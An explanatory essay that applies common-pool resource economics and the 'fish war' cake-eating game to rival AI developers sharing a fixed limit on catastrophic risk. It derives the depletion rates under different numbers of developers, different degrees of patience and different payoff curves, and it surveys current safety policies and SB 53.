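# How rival AI developers use up a shared limit on catastrophic risk, and what could slow them

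## What a shared limit on catastrophic AI risk is, and how developers would use it up

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that an advanced AI system causes, or helps people to cause, harm on a very large scale. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. The AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, sets a much lower threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Damage of $1 billion also counts, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A limit on catastrophic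 risk therefore needs one fixed definition of catastrophe, because accepting a 1% chance of 51 deaths is very different from accepting a 1% chance of the collapse of states.

Several companies and states can add to this risk at once. Suppose a society accepts only a fixed total from all of them together. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how rivals use a limited stock that none of them owns, usually fish. Their theory gives a first idea of how rival AI developers would use that total.

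### The risk allowance and the draws on it

The risk allowance is the fixed total of catastrophic risk that society may accept from AI over all time, expressed as a probability. The letter x stands for what remains of it. A developer is a company or state project able to build the most capable AI systems, and n is the number of developers. A draw is the part of the allowance that one developer uses in one period by training, running or releasing a system. If d₁ to dₙ are the draws of the n developers in year t, the account runs

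$$x_{t+1} = x_t - (d_{1,t} + d_{2,t} + \dots + d_{n,t}).$$

The capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy give an idea of how developers use up the allowance. A developer uses some of it when it releases a model that could help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, when it leaves the model's weights (the trained parameters) open to theft, or when it hands sensitive internal work to AI systems that might sabotage it. In the model that the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capabilities that have run ahead of safety go on producing risk during a pause, until safety research catches up. On that view, a developer whose capabilities are ahead of safety keeps using the allowance through its existing systems, even if it trains nothing new for a year.

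The numbers in this example are all invented. The lifetime limit is 1%, and five developers each use part of it at a steady rate. The last two columns show how much each developer has used by the time the limit is reached, first at current rates and then if only developer A halves its rate.

| Developer | Draw per year (percentage points) | Used by the end | Used by the end if A halves its draw |
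|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| All five | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years until the allowance is gone | | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Adding these small probabilities gives a close approximation of the total risk. If the five chances are independent, the exact risk in the first year is 0.2997% instead of 0.30%. Each draw counts against the limit even if no catastrophe follows.

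Developer A's restraint delays reaching the shared limit by eight months. In that time the other four use the 0.13 points that A gave up, so society still ends with a 1% risk, and only A has sacrificed anything for the delay.

Developers use up the shared limit because doing so is profitable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what caution costs a company: testing and research that sales may never repay, lucrative systems that it declines to build, and perhaps the advantage of being first. That advantage is uncertain, according to the paper, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better than the pioneers. A developer has less reason to hurry where being first is worth little.

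To judge whether rivals use up the allowance too fast, economists compare them with a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses all the draws to maximise the developers' combined payoff. The planner takes the 1% as given and decides only how to spread it over developers and years, so the public's interest enters only through the size of the limit. Unlike A, the planner counts the loss to B, C, D and E whenever A draws.

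### Why the allowance is a common pool

A common pool is a stock that many can use, where each use leaves less for others and users are hard to keep out. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, give these two marks for fisheries, groundwater, forests and grazing land, and call them subtractability and difficulty of exclusion. (They prefer the phrase "common-property resource"; "common pool" comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who wanted to keep the nature of a resource apart from the question of who owns it.)

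The allowance becomes subtractable only once a society fixes a total. Each tenth of a point that A uses is then unavailable to B. Without a total, one developer's dangerous release still makes the world riskier for everybody, but it does not reduce what a rival may do.

Exclusion is less clear-cut. Feeny and colleagues note that keeping users out may be expensive and, at the extreme, close to impossible. Few developers build the most capable systems, and lawmakers can identify them. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold few organisations reach. A government could in principle bar a company on its own territory from training such a model, which is easier than closing an ocean to boats, but it has no such power over a developer in another country. For this reason, Anthropic asks in its policy that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race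 to the bottom. The allowance therefore has the second mark, difficulty of exclusion, between states, but has it within a state only for as long as the government does not use the powers it could take.

What happens to a common pool depends on the rules for its use. Feeny and colleagues distinguish open access, where anyone may use the resource and nobody regulates it, from private, communal and state property. If a society announced a risk allowance without deciding who may use it, or how much, the allowance would be an open-access resource.

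In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) recounts from his papers that he found catches had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. His explanation was that a newcomer looks at the average catch per boat and ignores the fish that his own boat takes from the others. Under open access, where anyone may fish, boats therefore keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing and nobody earns a surplus. Gordon made this point central to *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), and his equations show how large the excess effort is. The fish population P shrinks with the total catch L (P = a − bL), the catch depends on fishing effort E and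 on the population (L = cEP), and a unit of effort costs q, measured in fish. Combining the first two equations gives L = acE/(1 + bcE). A sole owner stops adding effort when the last unit brings in exactly q. Under open access, effort grows until the average unit brings in q, which makes it 1 + √(ac/q) times the owner's. Nobody fishes at all unless ac is greater than q, so an open fishery always attracts more than twice the effort that would earn the most.

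The biologist Hardin (1968) made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* with the example of a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing. Each herdsman makes the same calculation and keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He also described the reverse case of pollution, in which people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something useful out. He thought pollution was harder to cure because air can't be fenced like a pasture, so he looked to coercive laws and taxes. AI risk is physically like pollution, since developers impose it on everyone else. A fixed allowance makes it resemble the pasture on paper, because it creates a limited quantity that someone could divide up, sell or place under one owner.

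Researchers have since disputed how far the prediction of ruin holds. Feeny and colleagues found that it held under open access, as with the depletion of whales in the open ocean. It often failed elsewhere. Japanese fishing communities with exclusive legal rights to their coasts kept outsiders away and regulated themselves, and so did Maine lobstermen, who defend territories they have no legal right to. Hardin had assumed that nobody controls a resource held in common. Karpoff (2021) makes a related criticism, that Hardin blamed free will in a finite world, whereas Gordon and other economists before Hardin had blamed use rights that exclude no one. For AI, this correction matters more than the prediction, because it makes the outcome depend on rules that developers and governments can still write. Gordon also described many fishermen who each ignore the others, but a handful of AI developers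 who watch one another and plan ahead are closer to the fleets in the "fish war", a later model in which each user chooses its catch knowing that the others will respond to what is left.

### Where the likeness to fish ends

Because fish breed, a fishery can yield a catch every year indefinitely, and Feeny and colleagues accordingly call a commons successful if its users leave later generations able to meet their needs from it. Steady use of the allowance cannot meet that standard, because any constant draw, however small, eventually exhausts it. Developers can keep within the allowance only if their draws shrink towards zero or stop. Progress in safety makes the next system's draw smaller but does not restore what has already been used. In this respect the allowance is more like an oil field, which does not refill. Feeny and colleagues describe how, after a Pennsylvania court decision of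 1889, American landowners gained title to oil only by bringing it to the surface, so each pumped as fast as possible from the shared pool.

An oil field eventually runs dry, and as fish become scarce, each one takes more effort to catch. In Gordon's theory, new boats stop entering a fishery when the catch no longer covers the fuel, because boats then stay in harbour. When x reaches zero, however, the next system a developer trains is no more expensive to build and earns just as much. People set the limit and may raise it, and it constrains developers only if someone enforces it.

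A case from Nepal suggests that declaring a limit is easier than enforcing it. According to Feeny and colleagues, the Nepalese government nationalised the country's forests in 1957 to stop deforestation. Villagers lost control of forests they had often managed together, the state did not manage them in their place, and deforestation sped up. The government began to restore communal rights in 1976. A shared risk limit with no enforcer would fail in a somewhat different way. Developers rush to use up a shared allowance when they expect to be shut out once it is gone. Without an enforcer, they have no reason to claim their share early, so they would exceed the limit at the pace set by ordinary competition.

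Fishermen who overfish ruin their own trade, whereas a developer that overdraws mostly endangers people who have no part in the business. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects the firms in their model only by ending their profits, and they observe that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the losses to society. Finally, a fisherman can weigh his catch, but a draw is a probability that is very hard to estimate.

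### Limits in force at the end of 2026

Developers set thresholds for their own models in published safety policies, which name the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, finds shared elements but treats each policy as a distinct approach. The thresholds are mostly stated in words. One framework, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), has three levels. "Moderate" leads to release, "high" to no release, and "critical" to a stop in development.

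A threshold of this sort doesn't include a probability, which makes it hard to calculate how much of the shared limit a developer uses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%; the highest scores were Meta's 22%, OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. xAI specified the size of the harm, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but no company expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Companies have since revised their policies, and Anthropic (2026) describes its new Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, which is at least a first step toward measuring one developer's use of the limit.

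Anthropic is also the company that has written most plainly about the shared problem. It explains in its policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations alone, though it makes some further promises that depend on what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions had presented some of the same measures as unilateral commitments. Even under the industry-wide recommendations, each developer would make a strong argument that its own systems are safe, with no limit on the combined risk from all developers. Five developers could each make such an argument and still each leave a small risk, and those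 risks would add up.

California's law also applies to each developer separately. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk in terms of what a frontier developer does with a frontier model. As CalMatters summarises the bill, each large developer must publish a safety framework for its own models and send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office will therefore hold assessments from several developers, but neither the statute nor the company policies nor the proposals below include a total across developers. This comparison leaves out the European Union's code of practice and many national laws and joint bodies, so a shared total could exist somewhere, though it is unlikely.

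The published idea closest to an allowance applies to a single company. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a "budget" to divide among different capabilities. A developer that wants to build better coding models might, for example, allocate more of it to cyber-misuse. In the paper's fictional example, a developer must have a certain level of security once a model reaches 60% on a hacking benchmark, to keep the chance of a given amount of economic damage below 1% per year. Because this limit resets each year, a developer that used the full 1% every year for fifty years would run a cumulative risk of nearly 40%. *CENTRY* (2026) likewise divides a total budget among the datasets, hardware and models of one organisation's system, and tracks how much each part uses.

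Other proposals cover multiple companies but set no limit on their combined risk. One, published in Lawfare, would make frontier companies share residual liability. If one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it, all the others cover the rest, each in proportion to an estimate of its own riskiness. This would give every developer a reason to care how much risk the others take, and the estimate, based on inputs such as computing power and revenue, is a crude measure of how much of a shared limit each developer uses. But the companies would pay only after the harm, and no developer would have to stop before then. Anthropic suggests in its policy that third parties should govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Such a body could track the developers' combined risk against a shared limit if someone set one.

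Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capabilities so that safety research can catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. If a shared limit were in force, the pause would reduce how much of it Anthropic uses through new releases and leave that much more for its rivals.

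## The fish war with a stock that does not regrow

When one developer holds back, its rivals find more of the allowance left, and each must decide how much of the extra to use. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), written when conflicts over fishing rights were frequent, studies the same decision for two countries that fish the same waters. In its model, every catch changes the stock that both countries find the next year.

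### Two countries and a growing stock

If an amount y of fish remains at the end of a year, it grows to y^α by the start of the next, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The units are chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. With α = 0.5, an unfished stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5 in one year and 0.71 in two, and then gradually approaches 1. Da Costa (2025) points out in *Fishing is not an easy game* that the countries eat their catch rather than sell it, so one country's catch can't lower the price the other gets, and they affect each other only through the fish stock.

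Each country's payoff in a year is the logarithm of its catch. Doubling the catch therefore always adds the same amount (0.69), so an extra tonne matters more to a country with a small catch. A payoff next year counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.95, next year's payoff counts 95% as much.

Levhari and Mirman assumed that each country sets its catch by a rule that depends only on the current stock. They looked for what is now called a Markov equilibrium, a pair of such rules where neither country gains by changing its rule alone. The assumption excludes threats such as "if you overfish this year, I will overfish for the next ten," because they depend on past catches.

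Amir and Nannerup (2000) derive the solution step by step in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. Two countries that manage the stock jointly take a fraction 1 − αδ of it each year. As rivals, each takes (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, joint managers take 52.5% of the fish a year and the stock settles at 0.475. Rivals together take 69%, and it settles at 0.31. Because the stock is smaller, the rivals also eat less in the long run, about 0.21 a year in total against 0.25 under joint management.

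So in this fishery restraint brings a permanent benefit, and even rivals never wipe out the fish, because a stock that follows y^α recovers very quickly when it is small. Levhari and Mirman also tried a rule in which the remaining fish multiply by a constant r each year. Da Costa calculates that under this rule, if r lies between 1/δ and 2/δ − 1, the stock grows forever under joint management but dies out under rivalry. For δ = 0.95, that range is natural growth of between 5.3% and 10.5% a year.

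The risk allowance is the case r = 1, so whatever the developers leave this year is what they have next year. The planner and the rivals both run it down, and they differ only in how fast.

### The planner's path

With n developers, the allowance shrinks each year by the sum of their draws, and the payoff of developer i is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t \log d_{i,t}.$$

Economists call this a cake-eating game because the players consume a shared stock that is never replenished. *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2015) solves it for a family of payoffs that differ somewhat from the logarithm. The logarithm gives a shorter solution, which relies only on the idea that, on the best path, nobody can gain by moving a little of a draw from one year to the next.

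In any given year the planner divides the total equally, because shifting a little risk from a developer with a large draw to one with a small draw adds more to the second payoff than it takes from the first. That leaves the timing. Suppose the planner postpones a tiny part ε of one developer's draw from year t to year t + 1. The slope of log d is 1/d, so the developer loses ε/d_t now and gains δε/d_{t+1}, counted at its present weight. On the best path the two are equal:

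$$\frac{1}{d_t} = \frac{\delta}{d_{t+1}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_{t+1} = \delta\, d_t.$$

Every draw is δ times the one before, and so is the total of all the draws, D. The planner has no reason to leave any of the allowance unused for ever, so the totals must add up to the whole of it:

$$D_0\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{D_0}{1-\delta} = x_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_0 = (1-\delta)\,x_0.$$

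The same argument applies in any later year, so the planner always uses the fraction 1 − δ of what remains. Each developer gets 1/n of that amount, so adding developers makes each draw smaller without changing the total.

### The rivals' path

Now each developer decides for itself. Suppose that every rival of developer A uses a fixed fraction s of whatever remains at the start of the year, and that A again considers postponing a tiny part ε of its draw. A loses ε/d_t, as before. Next year the allowance is larger by ε, but A's rivals see a larger allowance and draw more. Together they take (n − 1)s of the extra amount. A can recover only the rest if it wants to leave the allowance for later years as it would have been. Its condition is therefore

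$$\frac{1}{d_t} = \frac{\delta\,\bigl(1-(n-1)s\bigr)}{d_{t+1}}.$$

The planner's condition lacks the factor 1 − (n − 1)s, and that factor is the whole difference between the two paths. In equilibrium A uses the same fraction s as everyone else. Its draws then shrink in step with the allowance, which falls by the factor 1 − ns each year, so d_{t+1}/d_t = 1 − ns. Putting this into the condition gives

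$$1 - ns = \delta\,\bigl(1-(n-1)s\bigr)$$

$$1 - \delta = s\,\bigl(n-(n-1)\delta\bigr)$$

$$s = \frac{1-\delta}{n-(n-1)\delta}.$$

The developers together use n times this fraction each year. If no small change to a rule improves it, no large change does either, because the logarithm has diminishing returns throughout.

Published solutions for a growing stock confirm the result. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) and *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) both solve the fish war for any number of countries. Their formulas turn into the one above when α goes to 1, the value at which, as Alderborn and Marín-Solano note, the resource no longer renews itself. Amir and Nannerup explain that a player whose rivals look only at the current stock gains nothing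 by keeping track of the past, so A could not do better with a more elaborate rule.

A's rivals use part of whatever it saves. With five developers and δ = 0.95, the other four use 16.7% of it before A can draw on it a year later. Saving is therefore a worse investment for A than for the planner, so A saves less. The same is true of each of the others, which is why the allowance shrinks so much faster. This depends on rivals adjusting their draws to the amount they find. If everyone had to follow a list of draws fixed in advance, A's savings would still be there the next year.

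The same condition also gives A's best reply to any fractions the others choose. A should take 1 − δ of what its rivals leave, which is 5% at δ = 0.95. The planner also takes 5%, but for all five developers together, whereas here each developer takes its own 5%. If the other four kept to the planner's path and used 1% of the allowance each, A's best draw would be 4.8%, almost five times its share of the plan. Developers who choose for themselves therefore won't keep to the planner's path.

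The developers do not hold back, even though each knows how much remains, predicts the others correctly, and would be better off if they all held back. Alderborn and Marín-Solano compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Levhari and Mirman found their equilibrium by solving a game with a fixed last year and then making the game longer and longer. The method also works for the allowance. Suppose the developers divide the remaining allowance x equally in the last year, each taking x/n. With two years to go, each takes x/(n + δ), with three years to go x/(n + δ + δ²), and so on. As the end moves further away, the denominator approaches n + δ/(1 − δ), which gives the same s as before. For δ = 0.95 the second term is 19, so each of two rivals uses 1/21 of the remaining allowance every year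 and each of five uses 1/24, while the planner uses 1/20 for all of them together.

### The example with δ = 0.95

Each year the planner leaves 0.95 of the remaining allowance, two rivals leave 19/21 of it, and five rivals leave 19/24. After t years, the fractions of the original allowance left are therefore 0.95^t, (19/21)^t and (19/24)^t. Setting each fraction equal to 0.5 gives the time taken to use half the allowance, which for the planner is log 0.5 / log 0.95 = 13.5 years.

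| | Planner | Two rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the remaining allowance used each year | 5.0% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Years until half is gone | 13.5 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Left after ten years | 60% | 37% | 10% |

If the allowance is a 1% lifetime risk of catastrophe, five rivals use about 0.90 percentage points of it in the first ten years, compared with 0.40 for the planner. A fish stock harvested by five such rivals would have to grow by 26% a year to stay the same size.

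The developers in the earlier invented example drew at steady rates and reached the limit after 3.3 years. Rivals in the fish war each draw a fraction of what remains, so they slow down as the allowance shrinks and never quite use it up. In the very long run, both the rivals and the planner use almost all of it, so the public bears essentially the same 1% risk either way. Rivalry brings most of that risk forward into the first few years.

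Raising the limit would not make it last longer, because the fraction used each year does not depend on the limit's size. Five rivals with a 2% limit would use half of it in three years, just as they would with a 1% limit, but they would take twice as much risk each year.

### What the rivalry costs each developer

Developers who race draw more than the planner would allow them at first and less later on. The comparison is simple if q stands for n − (n − 1)δ, which is 1.05 for two rivals and 1.2 for five. In year k, counting the first year as 1, a developer on the planner's path draws (1 − δ)δ^{k−1}x/n, where x is the initial allowance. A racing developer draws

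$$\frac{1-\delta}{q}\left(\frac{\delta}{q}\right)^{k-1} x.$$

The second amount is n/q^k times the first. The next table shows both amounts for one of five developers under a 1% limit, in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Year | Draw on the planner's path | Draw when all five race | Racing draw as a multiple of the planner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 2.01 |
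| 10 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Payoffs are logarithms of draws, so racing changes a developer's payoff in year k by log(n/q^k) = log n − k log q. If the weight on each year falls by the factor δ, the weighted average of k is 1/(1 − δ), or 20 years. The weighted average change in payoff is therefore log n − 20 log q, which equals the change in year 20.

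Cutting every draw on the planner's path by a fraction c would change the payoff by log(1 − c) in every year. Racing is as bad for a developer as the cut that satisfies

$$1 - c = \frac{n}{q^{20}}.$$

For two rivals the right-hand side is 2/1.05²⁰ = 2/2.65 = 0.75, and for five it is 5/1.2²⁰ = 5/38.3 = 0.13. Each of the two rivals loses as much as it would if both stayed on the planner's path but cut every draw by about 25% forever. For five rivals, the equivalent cut is about 87%. Alderborn and Marín-Solano's general formula for the gain from full cooperation gives the same figures when the stock does not grow and the players discount in the ordinary way.

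The 87% deserves some caution, because all of the net loss comes late. With five rivals, each developer draws more than the planner would give it for the first eight years, and with two rivals, for the first fourteen. Total discounted payoffs stay ahead of the planner's path for about twenty years with five rivals and about forty with two, so a company that judged the race by its first ten years would see a net gain. The loss builds up later, when the racers are drawing almost nothing and the logarithmic payoff from very small draws is very low.

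This makes the size of the loss much less certain than the speed of depletion. The size of the loss depends on the assumptions that developers care about payoffs decades away and that the logarithm correctly describes what very small draws are worth to them. Other payoff functions give different speeds and losses. The loss also counts only what the developers lose, not what the public suffers or gains from having the risk concentrated in the early years.

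### What the model assumes

Alderborn and Marín-Solano list several limits of the fish war, and some matter more for AI than for fish. One is that the model assumes the players are alike. Levhari and Mirman relaxed this assumption a little by letting the two countries have different discount factors. If two rival developers have discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the impatient one uses 9.5% of the remaining allowance each year and the patient one uses 4.5%. The patient developer uses only slightly less than the 4.8% it would use against an equally patient rival, but the allowance shrinks by about 14% a year.

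In the logarithmic model, large and small developers use the same fraction of the stock. If one developer earns ten times as much as another from the same draw d, its payoff is log(10d), which is log d plus a constant, and the constant does not change the best rule. Steady progress in safety has no effect for the same reason. If the same amount of risk will allow a system twice as useful in ten years, every developer's payoff rises by the same amount whether or not they race, so nobody waits. This is hard to believe, because real developers might well postpone a risky release if they expected to make it much more safely later.

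The model also assumes that the developers move at the same moment each year, but this makes little difference. Da Costa reports that Levhari and Mirman solved a version in which one country fishes first and the other responds to its catch. If we apply that version to the allowance with δ = 0.95, the leader uses 5% and the follower uses 5% of the rest, so together they use 9.75%, compared with 9.5% when they move at the same time.

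A more serious assumption is that every developer knows how much of the allowance is left. In the model, the developers observe this amount, x, at the start of each year and apply their fractions to it. A real developer would have to estimate its competitors' draws as well as its own.

The model also treats a draw only as a subtraction from the shared limit. A catastrophe never happens in it, so no developer has to fear that its own draw, or a rival's, will end the business. This omission probably matters little under a 1% limit, since the chance that a catastrophe ever cuts the game short is at most about 1%. It would matter more if developers gave heavy weight to the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else.

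Each developer's payoff depends only on its own draws, so nobody gains from being ahead of the others. This is reasonable for a fishery where countries eat their own fish, but AI companies sell competing products, and a developer may want to draw more simply because a rival did. Even without this motive, the rivals in the fish war deplete the allowance faster than the planner does.

The model also assumes that developers must stop when the allowance runs out, but a real limit would stop them only if someone enforced it. The developers in the model save some of the allowance for later only because they can't use any more once it is gone.

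The logarithm of a draw falls without bound as the draw approaches zero, so a developer that drew nothing for a single year would suffer an infinite loss. Developers in the model therefore never stop drawing and never let the allowance run out. Actual companies can survive a year without a new release because they still have existing products to sell. The fish war thus exaggerates the loss from a complete pause, and it rules out by assumption that rivals could use up the whole allowance within a few years.

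## What makes the depletion faster or slower

The depletion speeds calculated for the fish war assume logarithmic payoffs. Real developers' payoffs probably follow some other curve, and how fast rivals use up the allowance depends heavily on the shape of that curve.

### How quickly the benefit of extra risk falls off

Economists describe the curve by the elasticity of marginal payoff, written η. If a developer draws 1% more, its payoff from the next small unit of risk falls by about η%. The payoff from a draw d is then d^{1−η}/(1−η), or log d when η = 1. Doubling a draw reduces the value of the next unit to 25% of what it was if η = 2, and to 71% if η = 0.5.

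When η is 1 or more, a developer needs to draw something every year. When η is below 1, a year without a draw has a payoff of zero, so a developer can take nearly everything early and draw nothing afterwards. A high η would fit a company that earns most of its money from modest systems and gains little from dangerous ones, while a low η would fit one whose revenue rises almost in step with the risk it takes. The resource models treat η as an input, so its value for AI is a guess.

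The formula for total use is simplest when developers draw continuously instead of once a year. Let ρ be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later payoffs lose weight; 5% corresponds closely to δ = 0.95. Suppose each of n developers draws at a rate of s times whatever remains. If developer A leaves a unit unused, its rivals draw it down at the rate (n − 1)s, and discounting takes another ρ. Waiting is worthwhile for A only if the benefit of a unit of risk rises fast enough to make up for both. All draws shrink at the rate ns, along with the allowance, so the benefit of a further unit rises at η times that rate. In equilibrium, therefore,

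$$\eta\, n s = \rho + (n-1)s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad ns = \frac{n\rho}{1-n(1-\eta)}.$$

The planner has no rivals to draw down its savings, so it uses ρ/η of the remainder a year. With ρ = 5% and five rivals, the rates are these:

| η | Planner, per year | Five rivals, per year | Years until half is gone: planner | Years until half is gone: rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 28 | 17 |
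| 1 | 5.0% | 25% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 50% | 12 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | no such equilibrium | 11 | – |

(These are continuous rates. A rate of 25% leaves 78% of the allowance after one year, close to the 79% that remains when five rivals decide once a year.)

The planner's rate barely doubles between the first row and the third, while the rivals' rate rises twelvefold. The difference comes from how A responds to the others. If R is the combined rate of A's rivals, A's best rate is

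$$\frac{\rho}{\eta} + \left(\frac{1}{\eta}-1\right)R.$$

At η = 1 the second term vanishes and A draws 5% whatever the others do. At η = 2, A slows down when its rivals speed up, because it wants to save more for the years when their draws will have left little. When η is below 1, A speeds up when its rivals do. At η = 0.9, if each of four rivals adds one percentage point, A adds 0.44 points, and the developers' responses to one another shrink until each draws 10%. At η = 0.8, A adds a full point in response to the same increase, so the developers never settle at a stable rate.

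The general condition is that η must exceed (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of developers. This threshold is 0.5 for two developers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Mitra and Sorger attribute this condition to Clemhout and Wan, who analysed the cake-eating game in continuous time in 1989.

When η is below (n − 1)/n, rivals draw on the allowance as fast as they can. Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, studied stocks that regrow, with a cap on how fast each player can harvest. He found that when η is at or below (n − 1)/n, harvesting at full speed until nothing is left is an equilibrium if the discount rate is at least as high as the stock's growth rate when it is nearly exhausted. An allowance that doesn't grow is an extreme case, with a growth rate of zero.

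To see why nobody holds back, suppose five developers draw at full speed and A leaves one unit for later. The allowance lasts slightly longer, but A gets only a fifth of the unit it saved. A unit drawn at full speed is worth on average 1/(1 − η) times as much as the last unit, so with n developers A recovers at most 1/(n(1 − η)) of what it gave up. For five developers and η = 0.7, that is two thirds, so A loses by holding back even before discounting.

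Mitra and Sorger, whose developers decide once a year, do not meet this limit. They find an equilibrium at every η below 1, provided that later payoffs count for less than present ones. The part that each developer uses, s, satisfies

$$(1-ns)^{\eta} = \delta\,\bigl(1-(n-1)s\bigr).$$

In the model, five rivals with δ = 0.95 together use up 32% of the remaining limit each year at η = 0.9, 53% at η = 0.8 and 75% at η = 0.7. Yearly use has a ceiling because the more A's rivals take in a year, the less is left for A to take that year, so beyond some point A has to take less. A continuous rate has no such ceiling, because a rival can always take faster for a shorter time.

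The annual equilibrium assumes that developers decide once a year, and they would use up the allowance much faster if they decided more often. If the five developers at η = 0.7 decided once a month, they would use 66% of the allowance in the first month. Shortening the interval further hardly changes this fraction, so they would use about two thirds in the first week if they decided weekly, or in the first day if they decided daily. The limit in continuous time therefore matters in practice, because below it depletion is slowed only by how often developers can act or how quickly they can build.

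### The number of developers and their patience

In Mitra and Sorger's game, identical players use up the stock faster when there are more of them and more slowly when they are more patient. With logarithmic utility and an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.95, five developers together use 21% of the remaining stock each year, ten use 34%, and twenty use 51%.

Patience alone does not end the race when η is low. Mitra and Sorger show that an equilibrium exists even when the players don't discount the future, as long as η is below (n − 1)/n. At η = 0.7, five developers who cared equally about every year would together still use 65% of the remainder at each decision. A planner that didn't discount would have no best plan, because it could always improve on any plan by spreading the draws more thinly.

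Developers also differ in patience, and the logarithmic case shows exactly who uses most. As before, each developer takes the fraction 1 − δ of what its rivals leave. Its draw is therefore r = (1 − δ)/δ times the amount left at the end of the year, and that amount is the same for everybody. Developer i's part of the allowance at the start of the year is

$$s_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}.$$

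Five developers with different discount factors would divide the allowance like this:

| Developer | Discount factor | Part of the remainder it uses each year | Part of the whole allowance it ends up using |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 17.2% | 55% |
| B | 0.90 | 7.6% | 24% |
| C | 0.95 | 3.6% | 12% |
| D | 0.97 | 2.1% | 7% |
| E | 0.99 | 0.7% | 2% |
| All five | | 31.3% | 100% |

The least patient developer uses more than half of the total. Mitra and Sorger prove that, with two players and any η below 1, the less patient player also uses more. Between two equally patient players, the one with the lower η uses more. Making either player more patient slows the depletion, but there is no general answer to how a change in one player affects how much the other uses.

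A company that might go out of business has reason to use up the shared limit faster, even if it cares about the future as much as its rivals do. If it has a 10% chance of closing each year, next year's payoffs count for 10% less, which lowers a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.855. It would then use more than three times as much of the limit each year as a rival that was sure to survive. Developers in financial trouble would therefore take a large part of the limit.

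### One developer that stops alone

If one of five equal developers, with logarithmic payoffs and δ = 0.95, decides never to draw again, total use falls from 20.8% of the remaining limit a year to 17.4%. Total use falls by less than the 4.2% that developer had been using, because the other four have more left to draw on and each raises its own draw from 4.2% to 4.3%. The model's developers would never choose to stop, so the decision has to come from outside the model, perhaps from a founder's conscience or a national law.

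That immediate response is small. Most of the saving is lost later, as the other developers keep drawing on an allowance that is larger than it would have been. Under a 1% limit, the developer that stops gives up 0.18 percentage points of risk over ten years. The other four together use 0.13 points more, so total risk falls by only 0.05 points. The allowance is half gone after 3.6 years instead of 3.0. In the end, each of the four uses 0.25 points instead of 0.20.

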